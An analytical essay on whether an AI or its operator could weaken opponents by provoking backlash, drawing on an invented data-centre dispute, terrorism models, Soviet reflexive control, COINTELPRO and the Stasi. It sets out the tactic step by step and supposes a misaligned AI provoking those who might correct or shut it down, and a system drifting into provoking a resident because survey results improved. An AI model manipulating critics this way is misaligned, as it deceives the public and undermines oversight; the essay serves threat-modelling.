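# Could a Capable AI Manage Its Opposition by Provoking and Exploiting Backlash?

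## What does it mean to manage critics by provoking them?

Managing critics by provoking them is a way of weakening opposition without answering it. One side does something likely to anger its opponents, then presents their reaction to the public as the real problem. If this works, the public turns against the opponents and loses interest in what angered them. Rulers have long used this method to start wars that their own people would otherwise have disliked, and police forces have used it against political groups they wanted to break up. In the AI version, the provoker is an AI system, or the company or government that runs one, and the opponents are the people trying to regulate it, correct it or shut it down.

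The idea that an AI could manage its critics by provoking them is a threat model. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. He compares it to the way NASA plans a space mission, where planners look for failures plausible enough to need attention but don't have to prove that the mission will fail. Bales has in mind catastrophes like human extinction or permanent dictatorship. Damage to a protest group's reputation is much less serious, but the same standard applies here, so the strategy has to be plausible enough to be worth checking for.

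A few words need fixed meanings.

- Critics, or the opposition, are people and groups trying to restrict, regulate, correct or shut down an AI system or its operator. A residents' association that petitions against a data centre is one example.
- The operator is the company, state or group that runs an AI system and directs its use, such as the firm that wants to build that data centre.
- The audience is the bystanders, voters, officials and journalists whose judgement decides who gains from a conflict. A county board with a vote on the building permit belongs to it.
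- A provocation is an act meant to draw a reaction that harms the one who reacts. A man who insults a protester until she swings at him, while his friend films, has provoked her in this sense.
- Backlash is a strong hostile reaction to an act, whoever it ends up helping: the flood of angry calls after a firm announces layoffs, say.
- Backfire is an attack on opponents that leaves the attacker worse off than if it had not attacked. Gray and Martin (2007), in *Backfires*, give the example of Dili in East Timor, where Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in 1991. Western journalists saw it, a filmmaker captured it on videotape, and support abroad for East Timor's independence rose enormously.

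Ritter, Sun and Tyson (2025), in *Backlash*, reviewed two decades of political science articles and found that researchers understand backlash in varied and conflicting ways. Ritter and colleagues use the word more narrowly than the definition above, to mean repression that was intended to quell dissent but spurs more of it.

### Five steps, in one town

The strategy has five steps: pick a target, provoke it, draw a reaction, frame that reaction for an audience, and collect the benefit. In an invented example, a company wants to build a data centre outside a town of nine thousand people. A residents' association objects, mainly because the cooling system would draw on the same aquifer as the town's wells. The county board votes on the permit in six weeks, and most of its members are undecided. The company uses an AI system to write its public statements and to follow local discussion online.

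Provocation starts with picking a target. The company could go after the whole association, the retired hydrologist whose figures the board finds hard to dismiss, or the handful of members who post angrily. In *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements*, the sociologist Gary Marx (1979) studied US authorities' actions toward protest movements over two decades and found that they often concentrated on leaders, the most visible and supposedly central part of a movement. For provocation, temper probably matters as much as rank. The company chooses the angry members and counts on the audience not to distinguish them from the hydrologist.

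The company then provokes the objectors. Its spokesman tells the local radio station that they are people who moved here for the view, and the company persuades the county to move the public hearing to a weekday morning, when most of them are at work. Both acts are legal and would pass for clumsiness. Timing also matters. *Backfire basics* (Martin, 2012) lists three things that affect how people react to news of an injustice: whether they already worry about that kind of abuse, what else is in the news, and whether anyone is ready to act. Martin was advising activists, but a company can use the same list. This one waits to provoke its critics until a week after vandals have damaged a substation in the next county.

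This step can also be done covertly. An agent provocateur secretly joins a group and urges it towards acts that will discredit or expose it. Online, an account can pose as a member and do much the same. As Gray and Martin explain, the agent aims to take away the advantage that challengers have as long as people see them behaving well.

The reaction is the part that the provoker does not control. Sixty people drive to the building site. Fifty-seven of them stand at the gate with placards, three cut the fence, and that evening somebody posts the site manager's home address. But the association could just as well have sent a polite letter, and then the plan would have failed. Maddox (2016), in *How to Start a War*, retells a case from 1697 that stalled at this point. Several men attacked an English woman and her children in Virginia, and suspicion fell on the neighbouring Piscataway people.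 According to colonial court records, an Iroquois agent had offered the ringleader a reward, in the hope that the English and the Piscataway would go to war and weaken each other. Maryland's governor chose to investigate and to deal with the individuals involved, and the war did not come. (The story rests partly on confessions from prisoners under threat of hanging, so the details deserve some caution.)

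Back in the town, the company frames what happened in a statement the next morning about the manager's frightened children, with a photograph of the fence and no mention of the aquifer. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", because whoever decides what a fight is about has gone a long way towards deciding who wins it. He also thought that the greatest danger to any public conflict, worse than a head-on attack, was a bigger, irrelevant conflict that drew attention away from it. The statement lets the company argue about fence-cutting, on which it has a very good answer, instead of water, on which it had no good one.

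Gray and Martin help explain why this works when it does. They argue that an attack rebounds on the attacker when people see it as unjust or excessive and news of it reaches a receptive audience. They developed the idea mostly from cases in which soldiers or police hurt people who were not fighting back. The company has arranged for both conditions to hold against the residents. Posting a home address does look unjust, and the press office makes sure the board hears of it. Gray and Martin call it "black backfire" when the perpetrator hides its own part and directs the outrage at the target. The term stretches the meaning of "backfire", since the attacker benefits.

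In the last step, the company gets four results that appear in Marx's table of ways to inhibit a movement: a bad public image for the critics, internal conflict, energy diverted into self-defence, and legal sanctions. Board members stop returning the hydrologist's calls. Two founders resign from the association because they will not share it with fence-cutters. Those who stay spend their evenings and donations on legal defence for the three. The county bans gatherings within 200 metres of the site.

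The resignations have a parallel among AI's national and international critics, who had long been quarrelling without provocation. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) describes infighting between people who prioritize AI's current harms and those who prioritize its future harms, and uses a formal model to explain why such splits benefit a common threat.

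The board approves the permit, but it might have done so anyway. Marx raised the same difficulty about the movements he studied. Small sectarian groups seem to split all the time without outside help, so a split after a provocation is weak evidence that the provocation caused it.

### Three kinds of actor

In the story so far, people at the company made the decisions and used the AI system as a tool for drafting and monitoring. Bales would classify this as misuse, the harm that malicious people do with AI. The motives are familiar, and a press office without AI could have done most of this work, but more slowly.

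A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would provoke critics to serve its own goals. Bales treats AI systems that seek power for themselves as a separate threat model from the one he develops. A misaligned system's critics are whoever might correct it or switch it off, which can include its own operator. If the system in the town pursued the data centre to gain computing power for itself, company safety staff who had doubts would be as much in its way as the residents are.

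A middle case fits neither description well. Suppose the company tells its system only to protect the company's reputation until the vote. The system tries many kinds of reply to residents online and keeps the kinds that precede better survey results. Teasing replies to one short-tempered member tend to precede ugly threads, which tend to precede a rise in support for the project, so the system sends more teasing replies. Nobody asked for a provocation, and the system has no aim beyond the one the company gave it. The closest category in Bales is the accident, which is harm that comes from a flawed system without human misuse, but the word is an awkward fit because the system repeats the behavior every evening on the strength of its results. If someone at the company notices the pattern, likes the survey results and leaves the system running, the case starts to become more like the first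 one.

### Persuasion, censorship and trolling

One way to tell provocation from some similar tactics is to ask whether the act would still be useful if the critics stayed calm. An advertisement about the tax revenue from the data centre would be, and so would a reply to the hydrologist, whether careful or misleading. Both try to persuade the audience directly. The remark about people who moved here for the view gains the company very little unless somebody loses their temper over it.

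Provocation differs from censorship in that it needs critics to be loud, at least for a while. The two can overlap at the fifth step, when the fence-cutting provides an excuse to ban gatherings and the ban suppresses criticism as censorship would.

Trolling for attention is closer to this strategy. Oxford University Press' *And the Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is…* (2025) defines "rage bait" as online content "deliberately designed to elicit anger or outrage", typically to increase traffic or engagement. A rage-baiter needs the reaction, so the calm-critics test does not rule them out. But a rage-baiter gets clicks whoever ends up looking foolish, whereas the strategy succeeds only if an audience comes to think worse of the critics. A single post could both attract clicks and discredit critics.

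### Causing a backlash or merely profiting from one

Suppose instead that the hearing moved because a pipe burst in the hall, and that the spokesman was tired and rude. Three people still cut the fence, and the press office, which had planned nothing, takes advantage of it. From the third step onwards, this story is identical to the earlier one, including the photograph. The company provoked a backlash by accident and then exploited it. Of everything on the list, this is the hardest to distinguish from the strategy, because the only difference is what someone intended before the reaction began.

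In *Ironies of Social Control*, Marx sorted the ways authorities contribute to rule-breaking along these lines. In escalation, they make matters worse without meaning to. His examples include New Haven in 1967, where police tear-gassed a small group of angry but law-abiding marchers and set off a small riot. In nonenforcement, they deliberately let violations happen, and in covert facilitation, they secretly encourage them. Marx adds that all three can be present in one incident. The company in the town could also choose nonenforcement. It might hear on Tuesday that someone plans to cut the fence on Saturday, warn nobody, and send a photographer.

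Critics' anger is poor evidence that someone planned to provoke them. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) study threats and uses of force between states that seem to strengthen the target's resolve when they ought to weaken it. They call this effect "provocation", so their use of the word doesn't require intent. The Peace Science Digest's summary of the research notes that even a minor or unintentional act can provoke if the target perceives it as a challenge to its honour.

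Benefiting from an incident is also weak evidence of having arranged it. In August 1964, US officials reported that North Vietnamese boats had fired on two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, though nobody on the destroyers or in the American aircraft had actually seen an enemy vessel. President Johnson used the report to win a mandate from Congress for escalating the war, and public opinion swung behind him. Many North Vietnamese officials reasoned from who benefited and concluded that Washington had engineered the incident as a pretext. They seem to have been wrong. Gray and Martin, who had a very large official record to draw on, report no indication that Washington engineered it. They class the incident as a "grey backfire", in which one side takes an event of uncertain origin and blames the other for it.

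A historian who counts only proven provocations will miss some real ones. Gray and Martin observe that when a covert operation succeeds, people believe the false story about who was to blame, so few cases are well documented. One of their documented cases is Northwoods, a 1962 US plan for terrorist attacks that would look like the work of Castro's Cuba. Nobody carried it out, and it became known only because documents later revealed it. It is an equally easy mistake to infer provocation from who benefited, which would include some provocations that never happened.

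Most of the evidence that can settle whether a provocation was deliberate dates from before the reaction, such as a memo that predicts the anger and welcomes it, or an impersonation account that leads back to the operator. Repetition is also evidence. If a company blundered once, gained by it, and then does the same thing in the next town, it is much harder to believe that it was just clumsy. For the system that was told only to protect a reputation, there may be no memo, because no person intended the provocation. Investigators would have to work from the system's own records of which replies it came to favour and what followed from them.

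## Why would anyone want their critics to react badly?

Someone who plans a provocation is betting that angry opponents will be more useful to them than calm ones. Political scientists have worked out this reasoning mostly for terrorism, where the stakes are far higher than in a dispute over a data centre. *The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) lists provocation among five strategies that terrorist groups use. The group attacks in the hope that the government will retaliate indiscriminately and hurt civilians on the group's own side, leading some of them to support the group.

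Such groups need this help from their enemy because they usually hate the regime much more than most citizens do. Telling people that the government is wicked achieves little, since the group would say so whether or not it was true. A raid on a village by government soldiers is more persuasive evidence. Kydd and Walter write that the Spanish government for years answered attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA by repressing the Basque community, which turned many Basques against the government, including people who did not condone the attacks.

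### What an audience learns from a reaction

*Rational Extremism* (Lake, 2002) explains why a harsh reaction changes moderates' minds. Moderates would accept a negotiated settlement, but they don't know whether the government would. A government that bargains hard might be reasonable and want a good deal, or it might intend to impose its terms by force. Moderates can't tell which from the bargaining alone, but massive retaliation makes them think the second is much more likely.

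In an invented example, a villager thinks there is a 20% chance that the government cares nothing for people like her. She expects an uncaring government to answer a bombing by shelling villages 80% of the time, and a decent one to do so 20% of the time, out of panic or bad intelligence. If the government shells villages, she should raise her estimate that it is uncaring to 50%. If the police arrest four suspects and leave the villages alone, she should lower it to about 6%. A provocation met with restraint therefore leaves the group worse off than before.

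Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson's *The Propaganda of the Deed* (2007) presents a formal model in which an extremist faction decides whether to attack, in the hope that the counterterror response will win it supporters at the expense of a more moderate faction. The response can radicalise people by damaging their economy or by changing what they think the government's motives are. In the model, provocation can succeed or fail, which fits the historical record, since popular support for terrorists has risen after some campaigns of violence and fallen after others. In a summary of the study by Washington University in St. Louis, Bueno de Mesquita says that governments have to reduce the threat while avoiding "signaling a lack of concern for the population's welfare", and that this is especially hard when the terrorists operate inside an ethnic or religious enclave.

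Kydd and Walter argue that a government is a good target for provocation only if it is capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the people whose support the group wants, and a government that never punishes indiscriminately can't be provoked. They also suspect that democracies are easier to provoke than dictatorships, because voters want to see their leaders act after an attack and can't see much of the careful work, such as infiltrating cells. The leaders of a protest group may be in a similar position, because their members can see a march but not a quiet meeting with a county official.

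The evidence that terrorists think this way is patchy. Osama bin Laden boasted in 2004 that al-Qaida had found it "easy for us to provoke this administration", but he said this three years after the September 11 attacks, so it is weak evidence of what he had planned. Lake gives the example of Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. McVeigh expected a crackdown that would make ordinary Americans rise up alongside the extreme right, but no uprising came. Carter (2012), in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks*, set out to test the idea on attacks in Western Europe between 1950 and 2004. In the abstract of the published version (2015), Carter writes that scholars did not know whether groups use violence to provoke a forceful response or to avoid one, and that existing theory was consistent with both.

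### When the stronger side provokes

In all these models, a weak group provokes a government. An AI company facing a residents' association is the stronger party. Kydd and Walter deliberately left states out of their analysis because they thought the opportunities and constraints were too different. The idea that audiences learn from reactions probably still applies, but much of the rest needs changing.

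Lake's extremists provoke because they are weak and need the government's own strength to do the damage. A government or a large company already has the strength but may lack an excuse to use it. The county in the earlier example could hardly have banned gatherings in response to a petition about an aquifer. This may be why agents provocateurs push activists away from nonviolence. Chase (2017), who argues for strategic nonviolent resistance, knew of no documented case in which a paid undercover agent had encouraged activists to keep their nonviolent discipline.

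The audience also reaches its verdict differently. Shelling hurts the villagers, but cutting a fence doesn't hurt the neighbours, so the company has to rely almost entirely on changing what people think of the residents' motives. The audience also has doubts about both sides. Shadmehr and Boleslavsky model a government that either represses activists or concedes to them, watched by a bystander who doesn't know whether the activists' demands are good or what the state intends. Their government represses and doesn't provoke, but a bystander in the town faces much the same uncertainty, because trouble at the gate could mean that the residents are hooligans or that the company drove decent people to it.

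A crowd is also easier to provoke than a government, which chooses its response more or less as one body. Suppose each of the sixty people who drove to the building site had only a 2% chance of doing something ugly, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do it is about 70%. The harder part for the company is then getting the audience to blame all sixty for what one or a few of them did.

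Finally, a stronger provoker usually has more to lose from discovery. ETA did not need to hide its responsibility for its bombings. Secrecy matters when the plan depends on the audience misunderstanding who started the trouble. In Lake's example from the beginning of the war in Bosnia, Serb extremists desecrated Serb graves so that people would blame Croats. A company that covertly provokes its critics also depends on secrecy, and it risks losing permits, customers and its reputation if it is discovered.

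### Reflexive control

Soviet military theorists developed a more general idea called reflexive control, in which one side feeds its opponent chosen information so that the opponent makes the decision the first side wants. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, traces the idea to V. A. Lefebvre, who described one enemy passing to another "the reasons or bases for making decisions". The opponent has to reach the decision independently, and the controlling side keeps secret which decision it wants.

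To do this, the controller needs a model of how the opponent thinks. Colonel S. Leonenko, one of the Russian officers Thomas discusses, wrote that a commander sorts incoming information through a "filter" of concepts, knowledge and experience, and that the controller's main task is to find the filter's weak point. Leonenko also graded how far ahead each side is thinking. If the data centre company insults the residents without considering how they will respond, its degree of reflex is zero. If it predicts their anger but assumes they aren't thinking about its plans, its degree is one. If the residents have also reached degree one and the company allows for this, the company's degree is two. The side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning.

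In 1997 another Russian colonel, S. A. Komov, published a list of methods that includes provocation by name. The list also includes exhaustion, which means getting the enemy to waste resources on useless operations, and division, which means getting the enemy to act against its own coalition's interests.

Thomas gives an example in which the stronger side did the provoking. In October 1993, opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the Russian parliament building. During a large demonstration supporting them, the police let protesters overrun a police communication post. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation between two senior officers about an imminent assault on the building, in which one officer kept insisting that they get "the Chechen", the parliament's speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out on the balcony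 and told the crowd to capture a television station, which gave Yeltsin his reason to act against them. Thomas heard this from one Interior Ministry lieutenant in 1994. Even if the broadcast happened as the lieutenant described, Khasbulatov and Rutskoi may have had other reasons for wanting the television station.

Other claimed successes have similar problems. Some Russians regard the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, as a classic case of reflexive control, because the Soviet Union exhausted itself trying to keep up. They infer a plan from its result, as North Vietnamese officials seem to have done over the Gulf of Tonkin. Kasapoglu, in a 2015 paper for the NATO Defense College, used Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 to argue that the theory deserves attention. De Kievit (2023), in *Reflexive Control in the Russo-Ukraine war*, examines how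 Russia applied it in its failed attempt to win a quick victory over Ukraine in 2022. Wadenstrom, in *When Russia Deceived Itself*, asks who had deceived whom, since the Kremlin's own picture of Ukraine was badly wrong. According to the encyclopedia article *Reflexive control*, some critics have called the theory pseudoscientific.

That seems too harsh on the basic idea. People do make different choices when someone changes what they see, and advertisers rely on this. But the examples don't show that anyone can reliably choose an opponent's decision in advance. This may not matter much for a provocation, because almost any ugly reaction from the residents would serve the company's purpose.

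### When does provocation pay?

Major General M. D. Ionov, an early advocate of reflexive control, warned that the enemy might discover the operation and take countermeasures. So a provoker has to weigh the chance of a useful reaction against several ways of losing. Ordinary expected-value arithmetic can put these on one line. Provocation pays when

**p[qB − (1 − q)L] − eX − c > 0**

The letters have the following meanings. The numbers are invented, and the units could be money, votes or anything else the provoker cares about.

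| Letter | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the critics overreact | 0.5 |
| q | chance that the audience blames the critics when they overreact | 0.6 |
| B | gain to the provoker if the audience blames the critics | 10 |
| L | loss to the provoker if the audience blames the provoker | 8 |
| e | chance that someone exposes the provocation | 0.1 at first |
| X | cost of exposure | 20 |
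| c | cost of acting | 0.2 |

The part in square brackets is the average value of an overreaction, which here is 0.6 × 10 minus 0.4 × 8, or 2.8. The critics overreact half the time, so overreactions add 1.4 to the plan's expected value. A 10% chance of exposure subtracts 2 and acting subtracts 0.2, which leaves −0.8. The plan breaks even when the chance of exposure is 6%. If q rises to 0.8, an overreaction is worth 6.4 on average and overreactions add 3.2, so the plan's expected value is 1 even when the chance of exposure is 10%.

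In this example, the provoker gains more from influencing the audience than from influencing the critics. At a 10% chance of exposure, the plan would become worthwhile if q rose from 60% to about 69%. To achieve the same result by enraging the critics more reliably, the provoker would have to raise p from 50% to about 79%. If q is below about 44%, the value in square brackets is negative, so enraging the critics more reliably makes the plan worse.

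Real values are hard to find. Experiments on how people judge protesters give some idea of q, and studies of repression that backfired give some idea of L. The chance of exposure is harder to estimate because the provocations that nobody exposed are missing from the record.

### What AI might change

AI would most obviously lower c, the cost of acting. In the example this hardly matters, because reducing c to zero would add only 0.2. A lower c matters more if it lets an operator provoke critics in fifty towns instead of one.

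AI would probably raise p as well. A system that reads everything a few hundred critics post could find the short-tempered ones and learn what provokes them. But critics can use AI too. Leonenko thought in 1995 that computers might make reflexive control harder, by helping an opponent process data and see through the deception, but that they might sometimes make it easier, because a computer lacks human intuition. Both points still seem reasonable, though today's systems are much better at reading intentions than the computers he had in mind.

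The effect on q could be positive or negative. An operator could raise q by using AI to try many framings and keep those that make the critics look worst. But if the audience already distrusts AI companies, it may side with the critics, which would lower q. Distrust would probably also raise L and X, since an AI company caught manipulating its critics would confirm what many people already feared.

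The direction of e is the least clear. An automated campaign involves fewer people who might confess or talk to a journalist, but it also tends to leave logs. B depends mostly on what the critics are threatening. A delayed permit might cost a company some money, but silencing the critics is worth much more when the threat is a law that would shut its system down.

### What the condition leaves out

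The condition treats each provocation as a single event. If each one has a 6% chance of exposure, a company that tries ten has about a 46% chance that at least one will be exposed, assuming the chances are independent. An audience that learns of one provocation is also likely to reconsider the earlier ones, so X grows with every success. But Lake thought repetition would also help the provoker, because each round of attack and retaliation would polarise a society further and steadily bring the extremists more support.

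Critics also learn, which the condition ignores by keeping p fixed. Kydd and Walter advise governments to answer provocation by going after the people responsible and sparing everyone around them. A residents' association could do something similar by quickly disowning the fence-cutters and sending the hydrologist to speak. Critics who see a provocation coming can also exploit it themselves. Thomas's list of reflexive-control methods, taken from the American analyst Clifford Reid, includes control over an opponent who is using reflexive control. The residents might guess that the company wants a scene, stay calm in front of its cameras, and publish their own recording of the spokesman's insults, in which case the provocation would have helped them.

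A real provocation usually has several audiences, and each may assign blame differently. Political Violence at Glance's *Why Would Police Risk Planting a Violent Protester?* discusses Brazil, where officials had spent months warning the public about dangerous rabble-rousers. Brazilian readers were therefore ready to believe the worst of a violent protester, but readers abroad had not heard the warnings and were much less inclined to. The data centre company has the same problem on a smaller scale. A photograph of a cut fence might win over the county board, but the company's engineers know why the public hearing was scheduled for a weekday morning, and they might blame the company and tell a reporter.

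## What have governments done to provoke and divide their opponents?

Historians know far more about covert provocation by governments than by companies, mostly because outsiders eventually got hold of government files. The best-documented programme is COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", which the American Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran against domestic political groups from 1956 to 1971. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated it, and the committee's main staff study, *COINTELPRO* (1976), draws on more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents and testimony from many of the agents involved.

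### COINTELPRO

The FBI approved 2,370 COINTELPRO actions, more than half of them against the Communist Party. Later programmes targeted the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, black nationalists, and the student and antiwar New Left. Every FBI witness told the Senate's Church Committee that the purpose was to prevent violence. The committee accepted this as one purpose, but it couldn't explain why agents, for example, anonymously mailed professors an article in favour of the Vietnam War. In about 28% of the actions, the FBI tried to set members of a group against each other or turn possible allies into enemies.

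In Chicago in December 1968, the Black Panther Party, a revolutionary black organisation, was discussing an alliance with the Blackstone Rangers, a heavily armed street gang. The talks were going badly because each leader wanted the other's group to join his own. The following month the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, authorised an anonymous letter to the Rangers' leader, Jeff Fort, falsely claiming that the Panthers were planning to have him killed. Agents in Chicago hoped that Fort would retaliate against the Panthers' leaders. Like the data centre company, they chose the target they thought easier to provoke. They had also considered writing to the Panthers about an invented Ranger plot, but decided that this wouldn't be productive because they thought the Panthers less prone to violence. The committee's staff, who described the episode in *The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the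 Black Panther Party*, found no evidence linking the letter to later clashes between the two groups.

In southern California the Panthers were already in a violent feud with a rival black nationalist group called US (as in "us and them"). In January 1969 US members shot dead two Panthers, Bunchy Carter and John Huggins, on a university campus in Los Angeles. A month later the FBI's San Diego office asked headquarters for permission to send the Panthers insulting cartoons that would seem to come from US, and it mailed the first in March.

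Then the feud in San Diego began to cool. On 27 March agents learned that the local Panther leader had promised not to hold a grudge over the killings, and they asked the same day to send three more cartoons. They mailed them about a week later, shortly after hearing that the two sides were talking again. On 4 April Panthers chased US members out of a park, and US members broke into a Panther meeting and roughed up a woman. The head of the San Diego office credited the cartoons for these clashes. US members killed two more Panthers, one in May and one in August, after which the office considered a new cartoon to help keep the feud going.

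US members killed four Panthers in all, two of them before the FBI's San Diego office mailed its first cartoon. The committee's staff could not trace any individual killing directly to the FBI, because the Panthers already lived amid so much violence. But the staff did establish "beyond doubt" that senior FBI officials wanted violent confrontations and approved tactics meant to produce them.

The provocations did not always work. In May 1970 the Los Angeles office reported that it doubted it could get the Panthers there to fight US, because they were physically afraid of US members and took care to avoid them. Headquarters also rejected some proposals. One was for a fake letter from a hired killer to a Panther leader, which it turned down on the grounds that the letter might count as extortion and later embarrass the FBI.

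These provocations mostly had no public audience, because the FBI wanted its opponents to hurt each other and didn't need bystanders to blame anyone. One plan was closer to the data centre company's. A field office got permission to arrange a meeting between an officer of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's nonviolent civil rights organisation, and the leader of a small antiwar veterans' group. The veterans' leader was angry with the Conference about money and was on leave from a mental hospital. Agents expected him to start a fight at the Conference's headquarters, which would bring the police, send him back to hospital and get the Conference bad publicity. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) also reports that agents trying to discredit student demonstrators with published photographs were told that "naturally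 the most obnoxious picture should be used".

From March 1970 the FBI tried to split the Panthers by turning Huey Newton, the party's leader in California, against Eldridge Cleaver, who was in exile in Algeria. Agents sent each camp letters complaining about the other, written as if from Panthers, students and white revolutionaries whom the FBI had invented. Early in 1971 headquarters gave 29 field offices eight days to propose further ways of disrupting the party. On 26 February Cleaver criticised the party's expulsions of members on television, and Newton expelled him. A month later the FBI declared the operation a success and began looking for new targets. Kathleen Cleaver, Eldridge's wife, told the committee that people in Algiers had not known whom to believe, though she attributed this to the whole situation and not only to the letters. Nobody knows how long the two men would have stayed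 allies without the FBI's interference.

COINTELPRO came to light because activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent copies of the files to newspapers. Hoover closed the programme in April. One of the stolen pages carried the word COINTELPRO, and Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, successfully sued the government for documents that explained what it meant. The Senate investigation followed.

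### Falsely labelling members as informers

FBI agents made loyal members of a group look like police informers, so that the others would stop trusting them. The FBI used this tactic, called a "snitch jacket", in all five programmes. In San Diego the target was a man who counselled people about the military draft. He happened to be present when federal agents arrested one draft violator, and he had visited the place where another was staying shortly before the second man's arrest. A real informer remarked at a meeting that this was strange. The field office later reported that the counsellor's colleagues had "completely ostracized" him.

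Falsely labelling someone an informer, known as putting a "snitch jacket" on them, was more dangerous in groups whose members had killed informers. When Los Angeles police arrested a Panther leader and four others, then released everyone but him, FBI headquarters authorised a rumour that he was still in custody because he had made a deal. George C. Moore, who headed the FBI section responsible, told the Church Committee that as far as he knew nobody had died because of a snitch jacket. When the committee asked whether this was luck or planning, he answered, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure."

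People believed such rumours partly because there were a lot of informers. The committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports* cite a government study which found that the FBI had used informers in 85% of the domestic intelligence investigations examined. A Panther could suspect the wrong comrade and still be right that somebody was informing. Falsely labelling someone an informer also took the FBI little effort, since a phone call or a remark at a meeting was enough, and the target had no good way to prove their innocence.

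### How the FBI chose its targets

How dangerous a group was did not reliably predict whether the FBI would target it. The FBI listed the Southern Christian Leadership Conference as a black nationalist "hate group", although the organisation was committed to nonviolence. When the committee asked why, Moore said that he couldn't explain it satisfactorily and that his section had inherited the case. The FBI seems to have targeted the Socialist Workers Party partly to be even-handed, since it already had a programme against the party's Communist rivals.

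In *There's Something Happening Here* (2004), the sociologist David Cunningham compared the FBI's campaigns against the Klan and the New Left. He found that the activity and violence of New Left groups explained little about how much the FBI acted against them, and that the FBI's own routines mattered more. Headquarters expected proposals even from field offices with hardly any New Left nearby, so agents found people to target. Cunningham also argues that the FBI mostly tried to control the Klan's violence but wanted to eliminate the New Left.

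Informers inside the groups had their own reasons to provoke. Gary Marx (1974) argued in *Thoughts on a Neglected Category of Social Movement Participant* that the work itself can push an informer from watching a group to inciting it. An informer has to look committed, and police handlers want something worth reporting. Some informers are also trying to stay out of jail, as Eustacio Martinez was when he agreed to spy for the federal firearms agency. In 1969 and 1970 he infiltrated Mexican-American groups in Texas and instigated violence, partly to keep up his cover as a militant and partly to set the others up for arrest.

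The pressures Marx describes don't require an order from superiors. The AI system in the town was in a similar position when it drifted into teasing a short-tempered resident.

### Zersetzung in East Germany

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had written rules for dividing political opponents. Its 1976 directive on handling cases against them, *Richtlinie Nr. 1/76*, has a section on *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"). The aim was to create, exploit and deepen differences among opponents until they were splintered, paralysed, disorganised and isolated. One method was to damage a person's reputation by mixing true, checkable facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to refute. Senior officers had to approve each plan, and plans against groups or prominent people went to the minister or his deputy.

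The Stasi had earlier preferred to arrest people. LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), an essay from the Brandenburg state office for the legacy of the dictatorship, attributes the move away from arrests to foreign policy. In the 1970s East Germany joined the United Nations, signed international commitments on human rights and let foreign embassies and press offices open in East Berlin. The government still wanted to suppress dissent, but foreigners were now watching, so it wanted less visible methods. The Stasi's college taught "operative psychology" to the officers who would design these methods.

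In November 1976 the Stasi arrested several members of an opposition circle in Jena but deliberately left one of them, Siegfried Reiprich, free. Interrogators then used the tactic known as a snitch jacket, falsely telling the prisoners, or hinting to them, that Reiprich had given evidence against them. The state later deported the prisoners to the West, where some of them discussed their suspicions of him in public. The rumour did not fully die until the Stasi's files became available after the regime fell.

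The Stasi's 1983 plan against a church peace group in Pankow, a district of Berlin, shows how a victim's reasonable reaction can help the provoker. Officers circulated photomontages suggesting that the group's pastor was having an affair. After four weeks she complained to the police. The Stasi had the police summon her friends, relatives and strangers for questioning, which spread the rumour much further. When she tried to withdraw the complaint, the police refused. Stasi staff also attended the group's public events in large numbers and steered the discussions, hoping to put off anyone who wanted a frank conversation.

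A similar Stasi operation against the dissident Wolfgang Templin failed. Strangers kept arriving at his home to buy or sell things because someone had answered their small ads in his name and made the best offer. Many of them were furious. Templin asked his visitors for the cards he had supposedly written, and as his collection grew, they became easier to calm because they could see that something odd was going on. He then received notice of a delivery of live chicks, and detectives came to ask about the scale of his business dealings. After Templin went public and the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a report, the Stasi stopped.

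Most of what outsiders know about Zersetzung comes from files that survived the regime's collapse in 1989 and 1990. In 2007 the commissioner for Stasi records in Saxony estimated that about 5,000 people had suffered lasting harm, although LAkD warns that the number is hard to establish.

The Stasi's surveillance did wider harm. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared East German counties with different numbers of informers per head, including neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. After reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted each other and public institutions less, had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed. The study covers surveillance in general, so it doesn't show how much of this harm came from Zersetzung and how much from knowing that a neighbour might be an informer.

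### British undercover policing

British police mostly infiltrated protest groups to collect information, and there is less evidence that they provoked anyone. The Metropolitan Police set up the Special Demonstration Squad in 1968 to gather intelligence about protests against the Vietnam War. Over the following decades, the squad and a later national unit gave about 139 officers false identities and sent them into more than 1,000 political groups, most of them left-wing, according to The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics*.

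Some undercover officers had sexual relationships with women who did not know that they were police. In September 2026, the public inquiry into undercover policing heard about an internal police report, probably from 2014 or 2015, that listed 24 allegations of such relationships against 19 officers. In the report, the police accepted that officers had done this to strengthen their cover and "for their own gratification", according to The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry*. Police Spies Out of Lives, which campaigns on behalf of the women, puts the number of women at 60 or more.

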